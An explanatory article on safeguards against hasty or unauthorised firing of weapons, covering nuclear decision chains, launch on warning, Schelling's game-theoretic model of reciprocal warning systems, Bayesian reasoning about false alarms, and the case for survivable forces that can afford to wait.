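# Safeguards against hasty or unauthorised use of weapons

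## How weapons come to be fired too soon or without authority

Safeguards on weapons are the devices, rules and habits that armed forces use to avoid firing when they should not. They include waiting periods, second opinions on a warning, locks that need a code, and rules about whose consent a crew needs to fire. Much of the thinking about them comes from the nuclear forces of the Cold War, when one mistaken launch could have started a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A crew with a few anti-aircraft missiles and half a minute to decide whether to fire faces the same problems.

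*Hasty use* means firing on the order of someone entitled to give it, but before the evidence justifies it. A president who orders retaliation because of a faulty radar reading acts hastily. *Unauthorised use* means firing by a person or system not entitled to make that decision. A submarine crew that launched on its own initiative would be acting without authority, even if enemy missiles were on their way.

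### From the first warning to the shot

A deliberate firing follows a series of steps called the *decision chain*. A sensor detects something, people or computers assess what it is, someone decides how to respond, an order goes out, a crew unlocks the weapon, and the weapon fires.

In the nuclear case, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars may detect the missiles some minutes later. Officers at a warning centre try to work out whether the signals come from an attack, a test, a space launch or an equipment fault. If an attack looks possible, they tell the national leader, who decides whether to retaliate. The order then goes to the crews with codes that *authenticate* it, meaning they prove it comes from someone entitled to give it. The crews check the codes, unlock the weapons and launch.

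An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so a leader who wants to fire before it lands has only a few minutes to decide. *Launch on warning* means retaliating after an attack is detected but before it lands. Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* points out that the United States and Russia both keep some of their nuclear forces ready to move on extremely short notice. Canadian Pugwash Group's *Launch on Warning* argues for giving up the option because it always carries some risk, however small, of a full-scale nuclear war started by a false warning alone.

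An air-defence battery, a group of missile launchers with a radar and a control post, goes through the same steps much faster. The radar picks up an aircraft. The operators look at its speed, height and course, and send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If an officer decides to engage, the order goes to a launcher, which fires a missile. The typical mistake here is to take an airliner for a bomber, or a friendly jet with a broken radio for an enemy.

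Computers can do much of this work, and militaries distinguish two ways of keeping a person involved. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. With a *human on the loop*, the system engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, because a system with a human on the loop will still fire. Requiring approval does not prevent *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A tired operator may approve every engagement that appears on the screen.

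Different safeguards act at different steps:

| Step | What can go wrong | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Birds, weather or a fault produce a signal that looks like an attack | Better sensors, and a second sensor of another kind |
| Assessment | Staff take a harmless signal for an attack, or an attack for a harmless signal | A fixed standard of evidence, and a second check |
| Decision | A leader or commander orders fire on weak evidence | Delay, consultation, and weapons that can survive a wait |
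| Order | Someone sends a false order, or a real one arrives garbled | Authentication |
| Unlocking | A crew member or a thief tries to arm the weapon | Coded locks, and *two-person control*, a rule that no one may reach or operate a weapon alone |
| Firing | A weapon goes off through a fault, or leaders change their minds | Safe design of the weapon, and procedures for recall |

Few of these safeguards can replace one another. A waiting period won't stop a rogue crew from firing, and a frightened president who holds the code can still open a coded lock.

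### Haste, disobedience and mechanical accident

People often confuse hasty use with unauthorised use. After the American election of 2016, the historian Alex Wellerstein kept hearing people ask whether any checks would keep a president from starting a nuclear war. In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) replied that people who ask this have the logic of the American command system backwards. The controls make sure that the president's order reaches the weapons and that nobody else's does. They therefore work mainly against unauthorised use and do not stop a hasty order from the president.

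Such controls have a good reputation for preventing unauthorised use. During the Cold War, Daniel Frei rated the chances of an unauthorised nuclear war as "practically zero" in a study with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, according to The New York Review of Books. Frei was judging the risk of war, but proper authority can also be missing at earlier steps. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes a night during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, when Blair was on duty in a missile bunker in Montana. A group of security officials ordered a worldwide alert that made thousands of nuclear weapons ready for immediate firing while President Nixon, the only person entitled to order their use, was asleep. He had gone to bed "under the influence" and knew nothing about the alert. It was not an order to fire, but it brought the weapons closer to use.

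In a mechanical accident, a weapon is released or fired without anyone deciding to use it, as when a bomb falls from an aircraft or a short circuit ignites a rocket. The safeguards are engineering ones, such as explosives that do not go off in a fire. An accident of this kind may kill a great many people where it happens, but it may not lead to a war. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller separated mechanical failure from human error and political misunderstanding. They were less worried that defective weapons would start a war by themselves than that people in charge of such weapons would judge badly.

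### Accidents, decisions and the urge to strike first

The economist Thomas Schelling had made the general argument in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). He began with the popular fears of the day: meteors or seagulls that look like missiles or aircraft on radar, a deranged officer, a nuclear bomb that falls out of an aeroplane. Accidents like these were easy to imagine, but Schelling found it much harder to trace how one would lead to war. The most careful attempt he could find was a thriller, Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American general tries to force his own country into attacking the Soviet Union.

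He answered that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision, but someone still has to make it with whatever information and time they have. Governments should therefore constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

A measure that causes more accidents may still reduce the risk of accidental war. Schelling gave the example of keeping some bombers in the air at all times. Even if this leads to more accidents than keeping them on the ground, enemy missiles cannot destroy airborne bombers on their runways, so the government that owns them has less reason to act on the first ambiguous signal.

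Schelling argues that a government might act on an ambiguous signal because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war gains an enormous advantage. If striking an hour sooner or later made no difference, the government could wait for better evidence. But when a first strike can destroy most of the other side's weapons on the ground, waiting may mean losing the means to reply. A leader who half believes that an attack is coming can then come to see a first strike as the cautious choice, because it would be a smaller disaster than the one it prevented.

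The other side is in the same position, and each knows it. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a book that first appeared in 1960, compared them to a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first; the householder can see this, which is a reason to shoot before the burglar does. One side's hurry gives the other a reason to hurry, even if neither wanted a fight. (Schelling's mathematical model of the spiral needs some further ingredient to set it going, such as plain nerves or a fallible warning system.)

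Deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to punish it, is harder in a crisis. In ordinary times, an enemy only has to believe that starting a war would be worse than peace. In a crisis, it must also believe that starting a war would be worse than waiting and perhaps being attacked. Weapons that are good for a surprise attack do not help here, because the enemy is afraid to wait when it fears they will be used in a first strike.

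Schelling's favourite historical example was the summer of 1914, when the armies of continental Europe mobilised by railway on timetables that were hard to interrupt and dangerous to stop. Zagare contested that reading in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, arguing that general war came because Austria–Hungary and Germany both misjudged Russia's will and believed it would stand aside, not because of haste. If Zagare is right, the most famous case of war by haste is a weak example. The argument about nuclear forces would lose a precedent, but it does not depend on 1914 because it follows from the advantage of striking first.

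*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) lists leaders' failures of self-control as a source of risk separate from accidents with their machinery. This strengthens Schelling's conclusion that safeguards should not depend on someone under pressure inventing a reason to wait.

### Schelling's catalogue of restraints

Across four of his texts, Schelling proposes constraining decisions through delay, double-checks, conservative alarms, and various mechanical and institutional controls.

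Delay comes first because the other safeguards need time to work. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), gave the rule as "When in doubt, wait". It added that waiting is safe only if neither side has to fire first to save its weapons from destruction. A force that can still retaliate after absorbing an attack is a *survivable force*. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a 1960 essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, recommended building strategic forces that are good at waiting out a crisis and not particularly good at starting a war. The idea is still part of American debates. Winnefeld's *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) called for an option to delay the response to a reported attack.

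Delay gives a country time to check whether a warning is real. It can do some of this checking alone, by tracing where a signal came from or comparing one sensor with another. How much this helps depends on whether the checks are separate. If two warning displays rely on the same faulty computer, their agreement is not evidence that the warning is real. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several supposedly separate checks a *common-cause failure*.

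Schelling's more unusual suggestion was to let the adversary check too. He proposed keeping some Russian observers at strategic points around the United States, able to look for themselves when invited and to report home at once through channels that Moscow trusted. A system for detecting preparations for a sneak attack has to find what a country is hiding, but in a false alarm the accused country wants to be believed. It needs a quick way to prove its innocence, because its word alone is usually not enough. The observers would have to be in place beforehand, since finding, briefing and transporting them after an alarm had begun would take too long.

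Conservative alarms work at the assessment step. The *alarm threshold* is the amount of evidence that a warning system or its staff require before treating a warning as an attack. A *conservative alarm* has a high threshold, so it treats doubtful evidence as no attack. Raising the threshold reduces *false alarms* (warnings of attack when none is under way) but increases *missed attacks* (real attacks that the warning system fails to report in time). *The Strategy of Conflict* illustrates the two errors with mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane and the reverse. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but with fixed resources, reducing one increases the other.

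The mechanical and institutional controls are more varied. Under positive control, a procedure that *Arms and Influence* mentions, bombers that take off on warning turn back unless they receive a further order confirming the mission, so they return to base if the message is lost. Schelling also noted tacit traffic rules, under which patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines to avoid causing alarm. Reliable communications and command procedures are also safeguards, and Schelling warned that underfunding could weaken protection against malfunction, confusion and mischief. Coded locks on the weapons themselves serve the same purpose.

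Even a sensible precaution can add to the pressure to act quickly that it was meant to reduce. Bombers returning from a flight need fuel, rest and maintenance, so for a while they are less ready and more vulnerable than if they had stayed on the ground. A leader who sends them up may soon have to choose between using them and accepting that weakness. Schelling saw the same problem in missiles that crews could not keep fuelled for long. Ending an alert therefore needs planning too. When both sides are on high alert, whichever relaxes first becomes more vulnerable, so Schelling wanted procedures for standing down in step, with a schedule that each side had thought through beforehand.

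### The always/never requirement

Nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise. The two halves of this *always/never requirement* conflict. A coded lock that stops a thief also stops a loyal crew if the code does not get through. Bombers that turn back without a confirming order will turn back in a real war if the enemy jams the radio. Under two-person control, a proper order cannot be carried out if one of the two people is dead.

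Schelling accepted that reducing the danger of false alarm below some level may create other dangers that outweigh it, so a designer cannot simply add safeguards until the risk of a wrongful shot is gone. That level depends on the weapon. A battery that waits another minute may lose the airfield it protects, while a submarine that nobody can find may lose very little by waiting a day.

Restraint can also be a political disadvantage, because a government that is visibly slow to fire is less frightening, and sometimes it wants to frighten. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds this tension in Schelling's own work. In July 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening West Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised planning any use of nuclear weapons as "a war of nerve", meant to raise the risk until Moscow gave way. That advice is hard to reconcile with making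 both sides calm enough to wait. *Arms and Influence* concedes that some fear of war by accident may make governments more careful, much as passengers sit stiller in a canoe than in a rowing boat.

The "never" half of the requirement is also harder to test than the other half. Crews can rehearse a launch and count the failures, but the main evidence for "never" is that no disaster has happened so far, and it is easy to read too much into that. Weiner (2023) criticises the habit of telling the history of nuclear near misses as though deterrence fails safe, with calm judgement and technical safeguards working when they are needed. A near miss that ended well may mean that a safeguard held, or that the fault happened to occur when tensions were low.

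## How strong the evidence must be before an alarm

Every alarm threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. To choose one sensibly, a designer has to know how likely a single alarm is to indicate a real attack, which depends only partly on sensor quality.

### What a single alarm proves

How far to believe an alarm depends on the warning system's accuracy and on the *prior probability* of attack, meaning how likely an attack was before the alarm came. Suppose a system catches 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm a year. Suppose also that in quiet times the prior probability is 1 in 10 million for any given hour, or about one attack in 1,100 years.

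We can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how likely an alarm is to be true. In any one hour, the chance of an attack that the system catches is 0.99 × 1/10,000,000. With one false alarm a year, or every 8,760 hours, the hourly chance of a false alarm is 1/8,760. This is about 1,150 times the chance of a true alarm, so in quiet times only about one alarm in 1,150 is true.

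In a crisis, the prior probability might be 1 in 10,000 per hour, or about 3% over thirteen days. The same alarm from the same machine would then have about a 46% chance of being true.

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of an alarm if an attack is under way divided by the chance of an alarm if it is not. Here the ratio is about 8,700. That is very strong evidence, but an attack is still improbable if the odds against it were 10 million to one before the alarm.

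One false alarm a year is a realistic figure for serious alarms. *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985) reports six between 1978 and 1980 at NORAD, the command that runs the American missile warning system. At that rate of two a year, an alarm during the crisis would be true about 30% of the time. Minor alerts were far more common. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American figures for 1977 to 1983, when staff met between 43 and 255 times a year because one sensor system had indicated a possible attack. At 255 a year, such an alert would be true about once in 300 times, even during the crisis.

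The prior is the weak point of this calculation, because there are too few past nuclear attacks to estimate it from. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that with so little evidence the probabilities may be fuzzy. A leader's guess about the enemy's intentions can affect the result as much as the radar data. In the example, the probability that the alarm is true falls to 8% if the crisis prior is ten times lower than assumed, and rises to 90% if it is ten times higher.

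A crisis may also make the sensors and their operators less reliable. Schelling thought that false alarms were more likely when forces were on extraordinary alert. If false alarms rose to a rate of ten a year during the crisis, the 46% would fall to 8%. Staff who allow for the greater danger but forget the higher rate of false alarms will believe an alarm too readily.

### What each error costs

Whether a probability of 46% justifies acting depends on how bad each possible error would be. The usual rule is to act when the odds of an attack exceed the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly failing to act. The probability must exceed 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 90% if attacking by mistake is nine times as bad as missing a real attack. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies a test of this kind to military deterrence and has the same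 difficulty, because the test needs a probability to start from.

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies the trade-off for an imagined alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. The alarm threshold is the number of votes required. Suppose each of four members independently votes to retaliate with a probability of 90% after a real attack and 10% after a false alarm. If two votes are enough, the alliance retaliates after 99.6% of real attacks and 5.2% of false alarms. Requiring three votes lowers these rates to 94.8% and 0.4%.

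Aambø compares thresholds by Youden's J, which is the first percentage minus the second, and usually finds that requiring a majority is best. In this example J is the same whether two or three votes are required, although requiring two leads to mistaken retaliation fourteen times as often. J gives both errors equal weight and does not account for how rare real attacks are. Both assumptions are hard to defend for a nuclear force, and requiring three votes looks much better than requiring two.

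The less harm an action would do, the less evidence it can require. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst deciding when to alert a superior, and uses the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as its case. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was considerable evidence that something was happening, but the Americans misread it. Each possible attack was fairly improbable, but an alert does little harm compared with the loss of a fleet. A warning centre can wake its officers on weak evidence and still require much stronger evidence before anyone fires.

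The word "conservative" can mean caution about either of two opposite mistakes. A conservative alarm risks missing a real attack, but Schelling also used the word for attacking too soon, when he worried that a frightened government might choose "the 'conservative' course of striking quickly". Orders should specify which mistake to avoid, because an officer told only to "be conservative" could defend either firing or waiting.

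In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling works out how many bombers would survive an attack, using the "conservative assumption" that the other side will strike first. The assumption does no harm in that calculation, but it is dangerous when someone reading a radar screen makes it.

### Schelling's model of two warning systems

When two hostile countries both have warning systems, a false alarm in one can lead it to attack the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could increase the danger of war even if both sides calculated rationally. The paper later became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

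Schelling first tried a simple game in which each side chooses whether to attack, knowing that the other has some fixed chance of attacking irrationally. The two sides' fears did not build on each other. Both attacked if the chance was high enough to make attacking the better choice, and otherwise both held back. According to Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, Schelling wanted intermediate outcomes, which this game could not produce. The solution was to let a frightened government adjust its warning system instead of deciding whether to attack. The adjustment makes the government more likely to attack by mistake.

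The model uses these quantities for each side:

- R is the chance that the side's warning system catches an incoming attack in time to prevent surprise.
- B = f(R) is the chance of a false alarm that provokes the side's own attack. It rises with R, because a more sensitive system makes more mistakes.
- A is the chance that the side attacks for some other reason, such as irrationality or an unauthorised launch.
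- P = A + B − AB is the chance that it attacks for either reason. (The last term avoids counting the overlap twice.)
- h is the value of winning by surprise, on a scale where peace is worth 1 and a war that both sides start at once is worth 0. Losing by surprise is worth −h.

A surprise attack succeeds only if the victim's warning system fails. The expected value for side 1 is therefore

V₁ = (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) + P₁(1 − P₂)h(1 − R₂) − P₂(1 − P₁)h(1 − R₁)

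The three terms stand for peace, an attack by side 1 alone and an attack by side 2 alone.

If side 1 makes its system slightly more sensitive while side 2 changes nothing, side 1 catches more of side 2's attacks. This benefit is worth P₂h(1 − B₁) per unit of R₁, because catching an attack is only useful if a false alarm has not already started a war.

The price is f′(R₁), the extra chance of a false alarm per unit of R₁, times the harm that a false alarm does. If side 2 was not attacking, side 1 throws away peace, worth 1, for a surprise attack worth h(1 − R₂). If side 2 happened to be attacking anyway, the false alarm is a stroke of luck and saves side 1 an expected loss of h(1 − R₁). The best setting is where benefit and price are equal:

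f′(R₁) = P₂h(1 − B₁) / {(1 − P₂)(1 − h(1 − R₂)) − P₂h(1 − R₁)}

Side 1's own A does not appear because the benefit and the downside both contain the factor 1 − A₁, which cancels. Both contain it because a warning system makes no difference to a government that is attacking for other reasons.

When side 2 becomes more dangerous, P₂ rises, the right-hand side grows, and side 1 should accept more false alarms. The expression in curly brackets is positive only while side 1 prefers peace to attacking outright. As it approaches zero, the best sensitivity rises steeply, and if it falls below zero, side 1 would do better to attack without waiting for an alarm.

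### A worked case

Let both sides be alike, with h = 0.5 and f(R) = 0.1R². A system that catches half of all attacks then has a 2.5% chance of provoking a war by false alarm, and one that catches every attack has a 10% chance. With f′(R) = 0.2R and equal settings on both sides, the condition reduces to

R(1 + R − 2P) = 5P(1 − 0.1R²)

If A is 0.02, the solution is R ≈ 0.10 and B ≈ 0.001. If A rises to 0.10, as it might in a crisis, the solution is R ≈ 0.48 and B ≈ 0.023. The chance of attack for other reasons (A) has then risen fivefold, and the chance of attack by false alarm (B) more than twentyfold.

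In this example, however, the two sides do not keep raising R in response to each other. Suppose both have R = 0.10 when A jumps to 0.10. Each side's best reply is to raise R to about 0.52. Once each sees what the other has done, both lower R and settle at about 0.48. A more alert opponent gives more false alarms, which is a reason to be more sensitive, but it is also harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would do more harm. The second effect is slightly stronger here.

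Schelling allowed for this possibility. With other curves the adjustments can reinforce each other, but they still die out if s₁ × s₂ is less than 1, where s₁ is the ratio of side 1's rise in B to the small rise in side 2's B that prompted it, and s₂ is the corresponding ratio for side 2. Wilson drew the curves for a simple choice of f and found two possible resting points, only one of them stable.

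Wilson traces this method to the models of national income that Schelling worked on as a young economist. The assumption that each side reacts to the other's present setting, and never anticipates its next one, also came from economics, and nobody had observed it in a warning centre. However, Schelling reached the same settings by assuming instead that each side knows how the other's equipment works but cannot see the threshold the other has chosen.

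### Why both sides end up worse off

When the two sides are alike, the gains from surprising the other side and the losses from being surprised cancel out, so the value of the game to each side is the chance that neither attacks, (1 − P)². With A = 0.10, this is 81% if there are no warning systems and about 77% if both sides use their best settings.

The "best" settings make things worse because each side counts only its own gains and losses. With no warning systems, the value to each side is 0.81. If one side alone installs a system, its best setting is R ≈ 0.57. Its own value rises to about 0.82, but the other side's falls to about 0.75 because its opponent is now harder to surprise and more likely to attack by mistake. The other side can then do better by installing a system too, which leaves both at 0.77. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each side does better by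 installing a system whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

Schelling compares the two sides to armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark. Each is a little too ready to shoot because he gives more weight to the burglar who might kill him than to the colleague he might kill. Both would be safer if they could agree to be slower to shoot.

In the model, having no warning at all is not always best. A side that is much less likely than the other to attack for other reasons may prefer that both have some warning. If winning by surprise is worth more than peace (h greater than 1), some chance of detection is needed to reduce the temptation to attack. A third hostile country also gives both sides a reason to stay alert, although they can still gain if each is somewhat less sensitive towards the other.

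### Agreeing on a threshold

Two governments might try to agree on higher thresholds for raising an alarm. Inspectors could count radars and read their specifications, but the threshold also depends on how long officers will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency. Inspectors can't check those decisions beforehand, and the officers themselves may not know what they will decide.

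An agreement on thresholds would also be hard to enforce. A border violation can lead to a protest or a demand for compensation, but the first visible sign that a country has broken an agreement on thresholds may be a nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar problem with proposals to take missiles off alert, many of which have made no progress, largely because neither side could reliably check whether the other had secretly put its missiles back on alert. There is a political obstacle too, since a fair bargain might require a government to admit that it has some chance of attacking for no good reason.

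Schelling instead proposed changes that the other side can see. A country can give up some of its ability to make a surprise attack, which gives its opponent less reason to keep a sensitive alarm. The richer side can also help pay for the poorer side's warning system, since it has good reason to want its opponent to be able to tell a seagull from a bomber.

### Better sensors can make matters worse

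A better warning system, however, does not always reduce the danger. Suppose engineers halve the false alarms at every level of sensitivity, so that f(R) = 0.05R². Both sides would be safer than before if they kept their old settings. But raising sensitivity now adds fewer false alarms, so each side raises it. The table shows the outcome when A = 0.10 and h = 0.5.

| Warning system on both sides | R | B | Chance that neither side attacks |
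|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 81.0% |
| f(R) = 0.1R² | 0.48 | 0.023 | 77.4% |
| f(R) = 0.05R² | 0.81 | 0.033 | 75.8% |
| f(R) = 0.01R² | 1.00 | 0.010 | 79.4% |

In this example, halving the false alarms makes war more likely. Cutting them to a tenth makes it less likely, because R cannot go above 1, so the sides cannot use all of the improvement to raise it. Schelling called harmful changes of this kind "perverse innovations", though he blamed those that raise the marginal cost of sensitivity, and here the harm comes from lowering it.

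*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) reviews later models of conflict and describes a related effect, credited to Fearon, in which signals of middling quality are in some cases the worst. Such a signal can be good enough to believe and still wrong fairly often. The side receiving a less reliable signal mostly ignores it, and a signal that is hardly ever wrong seldom causes trouble.

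A more detailed alarm may fail to reduce attacks. In one model of deterrence, an attacker weighs the risk of retaliation by a defender who sees only an imperfect sign of what the attacker did. Suppose the old alarm meant "attack", and a new one distinguishes "probable attack" from "certain attack". The defender may stop retaliating on "probable", since it is weaker evidence than the old alarm. Attacking then becomes more attractive, and attacks grow more frequent until the defender is again willing to retaliate on "probable".

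Rarer false alarms are also more convincing. In the Bayesian example, cutting the rate from one a year to one in ten years raises the crisis figure from 46% to about 90%. That is the purpose of a better system, but it also makes the remaining false alarms much more dangerous. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found something similar in a model of two groups who repeatedly misread each other and remember only the most recent events. As misreadings become rarer, each does more damage to trust and starts a longer conflict, so the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero. The result depends on that short memory, so it may not apply to real governments, which keep records.

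Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond to later ones. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) studies how people become less likely to leave a building after repeated drills and false bomb threats. Schelling's model doesn't include this effect, so in his model a lower threshold always catches more attacks. With a human crew, a threshold may be so low that lowering it further causes more missed attacks as well as more false alarms, because the crew stops taking alarms seriously.

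### Does a false alarm lead straight to an attack?

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. One is that A is fixed. Warning systems may deter some deliberate attacks by making retaliation more certain, so abolishing them could raise A and cancel the benefit. In Aambø's model, however, a calculating enemy holds back if the chance of retaliation is at least g/(g + c), where g is what it gains from an unanswered attack and c is what it loses from retaliation. If c is 99 times g, a 1% chance is enough. For a country with nuclear weapons, this is an argument for a high threshold, at least against enemies who think this way.

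The model also leaves out time. Schelling acknowledged that B should be a chance per unit of time, while 1 − R is a chance of error per attack. If B is 2.3% for one week of a crisis, it is about 9% over four weeks. The best threshold is therefore likely to be higher for a long crisis than for a short one.

By far the most important assumption in B, the chance of a false alarm that provokes an attack, is that no officer will doubt the alarm and no leader will decide to wait. There was some reason for this in the 1950s. Wilson recounts that Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had argued that bombers must respond to ambiguous evidence, and therefore to false alarms, or they might not respond to a real attack. But Wohlstetter also proposed that the bombers turn back unless they received a further order, so even then a false alarm was supposed to launch the aircraft without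 starting the war.

Barrett and colleagues describe the later American procedure as a series of conferences. When one sensor system gives a signal, staff investigate it. If a second system confirms it, a higher-level conference assesses the threat. Only a high-confidence assessment goes to the president, who can still decide not to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, hundreds of alerts reached the first stage, a handful reached the second, and none led to a launch.

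These intermediate steps change Schelling's result a good deal. If only one in a hundred of the false alarms in the worked case led to an attack, f(R) would be 0.001R². Both sides would then choose R = 1, and the chance of peace would be 80.8%, almost the same as with no warning systems. But the checks have to tell false alarms from true ones, because a leader who disregards 99 alarms in 100 whatever their cause lowers R along with B.

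The checks may also be weakest in a crisis, when they matter most. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods both countries require evidence from two kinds of sensor before leaders consider a launch, but that in a crisis an unresolved signal from one kind may be enough. Schelling's model predicts this lower threshold when the other side seems more dangerous. However, Barrett and colleagues are making an assumption about secret procedures, so it does not confirm the prediction.

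The chance that a leader would launch after a false alarm is even harder to estimate, because no leader has ever done so. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the cases in which no one launched. After n cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). Six cases give an estimate of one in eight, which mainly reflects how few cases there are. Their range for the yearly probability of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia through a false alarm is 0.02% to 7%, and the leader's decision is one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

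Schelling noticed that hesitation can be calming if the other side knows about it. There is less reason to shoot first at a burglar who may have forgotten to load his gun. But preparations that stop short of an attack can still alarm the other side. In April 1958, when the head of America's bomber force explained the turn-back procedure to the National Security Council, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets, each sent up on a mistaken warning, could meet over the Arctic and each take the other as proof that the warning had been true.

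## Delay, and forces that can afford to wait

A government that doubts an alarm can wait for better evidence if it will still be able to retaliate afterwards. Schelling described two ways to secure the ability to retaliate. A country can detect an attack early enough to launch before it lands, or it can own weapons that would survive the attack. Money spent on radars for the first cannot also buy submarines for the second, and only the second lets a government wait when it doubts a warning.

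### The minutes available

The United States became able to launch on warning in the early 1970s, when it began to deploy satellites that could detect a missile within about a minute of lift-off. Blair has published a timetable of what would follow a Russian launch of land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres |
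| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
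| 17–17.5 | The president chooses a response and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends out the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the weapons and send the launch signal |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

This timeline leaves very little spare time. The president hears the first briefing before the radars have confirmed anything, and if they confirm the attack only at minute 15, he has two minutes left to consider it. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds. According to Blair, the warning crews in the two most frightening false alarms of the Cold War took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three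 that the procedure allowed, and lost their jobs for it.

Other attacks would leave less time. A ballistic missile from a submarine in the Atlantic could arrive in about 15 minutes, before the president in this timetable has decided. Cruise missiles fired from near the coast might reach Washington without any warning.

Only the silo missiles, a minority of the weapons, have to launch before the attack lands. Even if the president decided on schedule, the submarines would start firing after the first Russian warheads had exploded, and the bombers would need eight to twelve hours. But every crew needs an order, which requires a living person with the authority to give it and a working link to send it.

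### A rule for waiting

The previous section's test for acting on an alarm can be turned into a rule for waiting. Let q be the chance that the attack is real, W the harm from starting a war by mistake, and L the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. L includes the weapons lost on the ground, the chance that no order to retaliate gets out, and any later damage that a prompt strike on the enemy's remaining missiles would have prevented. It excludes the damage from warheads already on their way, because they will land whether or not the victim has fired.

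Firing at once has an expected cost of (1 − q)W, and waiting has an expected cost of qL. Waiting is therefore better as long as

q < W / (W + L)

The limit is 50% if L equals W, about 95% if L is a twentieth of W, and 9% if L is ten times W. The crisis alarm in the earlier example had a 46% chance of being true, so a leader who followed the rule would wait if L were equal to W or smaller, and would fire if L were ten times W. In quiet times, when only one alarm in 1,150 was true, the leader would wait even if L were a thousand times W.

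L is also zero until the last moment when the weapons can still get away, because a leader who waits until then can still fire them. If the order can go out at minute 17, being confident at minute 12, however strongly, is no reason to launch then. Deciding earlier only leaves a margin for delays in sending the order.

Nobody can measure W and L, but the rule still shows what a government can change. During an alarm, a leader can do little about q except wait for more evidence, but a government can reduce L years beforehand by protecting its weapons and its means of command. Schelling thought this gives "double security", because the enemy can then safely wait too.

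### Submarines, silos and mobile missiles

Submarines at sea come closest to making L small. The Federation of American Scientists counts about 970 American warheads on submarines and 400 on silo missiles, according to Mail.ru's *США раскрыли данные о своем ядерном арсенале* (2026). An attack that destroyed every silo missile before launch would remove less than 30% of the warheads on American missiles, although any submarines caught in port would add to the loss.

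Many of the silo missiles would probably survive as well. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds survived. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and not worth hitting.

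Weapons that can survive an attack are expensive. Schelling noted that Polaris, the first American missile submarine, cost far more per missile than other systems, and that the extra money bought protection rather than more ability to attack. He thought a country could build a slow-reacting force on its own but would gain more if its enemy did the same, since each would then have less reason to prepare to destroy the other's weapons on the ground.

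Communications are more vulnerable than the submarines. Blair estimates that the submarines could hold out for days, weeks or months, but that the network that sends their orders would probably collapse within minutes or hours of an attack. During the Cold War the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times to take over if the ground posts were lost. While serving in its support unit, Blair learned of studies predicting that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Engineers have since protected the electronics of such aircraft, but Blair regards the network as a patchwork that the Pentagon neglected while it bought weapons. The Navy's E-6B aircraft now relay orders to submarines and can launch silo missiles if the underground launch centres are out of action. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based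 U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* describes how a crew practised this over Montana in September 2026 by sending test commands to silos, without launching a missile.

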